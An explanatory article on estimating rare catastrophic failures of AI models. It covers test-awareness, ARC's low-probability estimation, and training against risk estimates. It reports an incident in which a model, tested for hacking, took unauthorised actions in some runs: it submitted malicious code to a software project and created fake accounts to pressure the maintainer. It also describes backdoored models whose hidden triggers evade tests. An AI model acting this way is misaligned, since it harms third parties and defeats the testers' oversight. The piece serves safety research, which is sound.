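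A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse, because it believes nobody real is involved, and this would make the estimate too high. A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, raised this possibility. The institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that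 no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that the situation was a test may therefore not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

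Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. Newer models behaved better in these scenarios, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous if the test isn't fully isolated, and the incident supports this concern.

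Security engineers have long dealt with threats that respond to defenses, and they often avoid giving an attack a fixed probability. If a plant strengthens its front gate, an attacker who learns of this can try the fence instead, so the record of past attacks on the gate is a poor guide to the future. Analysts planning a nuclear site's protection commonly assume an attack by a group with a given size, equipment and knowledge. They then estimate the chance that the guards and barriers will stop it, which doesn't require forecasting how often attacks will happen.

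The Alignment Research Center takes a similar approach to red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. It treats a red team as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities, and asks how likely one attempt is to succeed. The answer matters even if every attempt so far has failed. If users make a billion similar attempts, a chance of 10⁻⁵ means about 10,000 successes, while a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ almost certainly means none. But the estimate still depends on the red team's methods, and real attackers may have better ones.

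### Lowering the estimate instead of trusting it

An estimate could be useful even if its value doesn't match the failure rate in real use. ARC's alternative is to treat it as a quantity to minimise during training:

1. Construct an input distribution on which the estimator gives a relatively high probability of catastrophe.
2. Adjust the network's weights to lower that estimate, while keeping the network useful.
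3. Construct a new distribution and repeat.

As Wu and Hilton explain, this generalises adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the network on them. If the estimator uses importance sampling, the two methods are essentially the same, because the estimate is positive only when a search has found such an input. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that estimators based on activations could offer something new, because they don't need to find one. Suppose a network fails on one input in ten million from a constructed distribution. In 99.9% of cases, a sample of ten thousand inputs would contain no failures for adversarial training to use, but a good estimator would still show which changes to the weights make failure less likely.

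This partly answers the objection about correlations in the world, because the constructed distribution only has to give some probability to any input the network might meet, and doesn't have to match real use. Such a distribution might also expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, like the one in Hilton's example that waits for the year 2032. Even a model that recognises tests almost perfectly should occasionally miss one.

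A distribution that is both wide and realistic is hard to construct. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs or having other AI systems modify them. Completely random inputs would include every possible trigger, but almost none of them would resemble anything the network will receive in use. Training on them might still make the network safer, though it would mostly address failures that don't matter. A more realistic distribution requires somebody to guess what kinds of situations might lead to bad behaviour without having a single example.

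Training can also lower an estimate by exploiting its errors. Suppose the estimator treats certain conditions as independent when they occur together. The network could then reach a low estimate by making its bad behaviour depend on several of them at once, while misbehaving almost as often as before. Training can therefore enlarge an error that would be minor in a one-off measurement.

Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments come closest to testing this danger, although they trained models to make the forecast of Jones and colleagues more accurate, not to lower it. In the password game, an early version of their training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%, because a riskier model can be easier to predict. They then blocked changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk. In the main experiment, the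 revised training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

The score measured only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 full replies from a larger model before and after training. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. After training, it never leaked the password. This is encouraging, but the researchers could run the check only because they knew what a leak looks like. They warn that training against any risk score can make it a worse measure of safety.

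Some triggers would escape even an accurate estimator. If a model's trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, any distribution that people can construct today gives it a probability so small that training would have almost no effect on the model's response to it. ARC acknowledges that its suggestions would not catch every deceptive model. A model might choose a puzzle it expects someone to solve, or a future event it can predict better than its testers. The estimate would then have to include that prediction.
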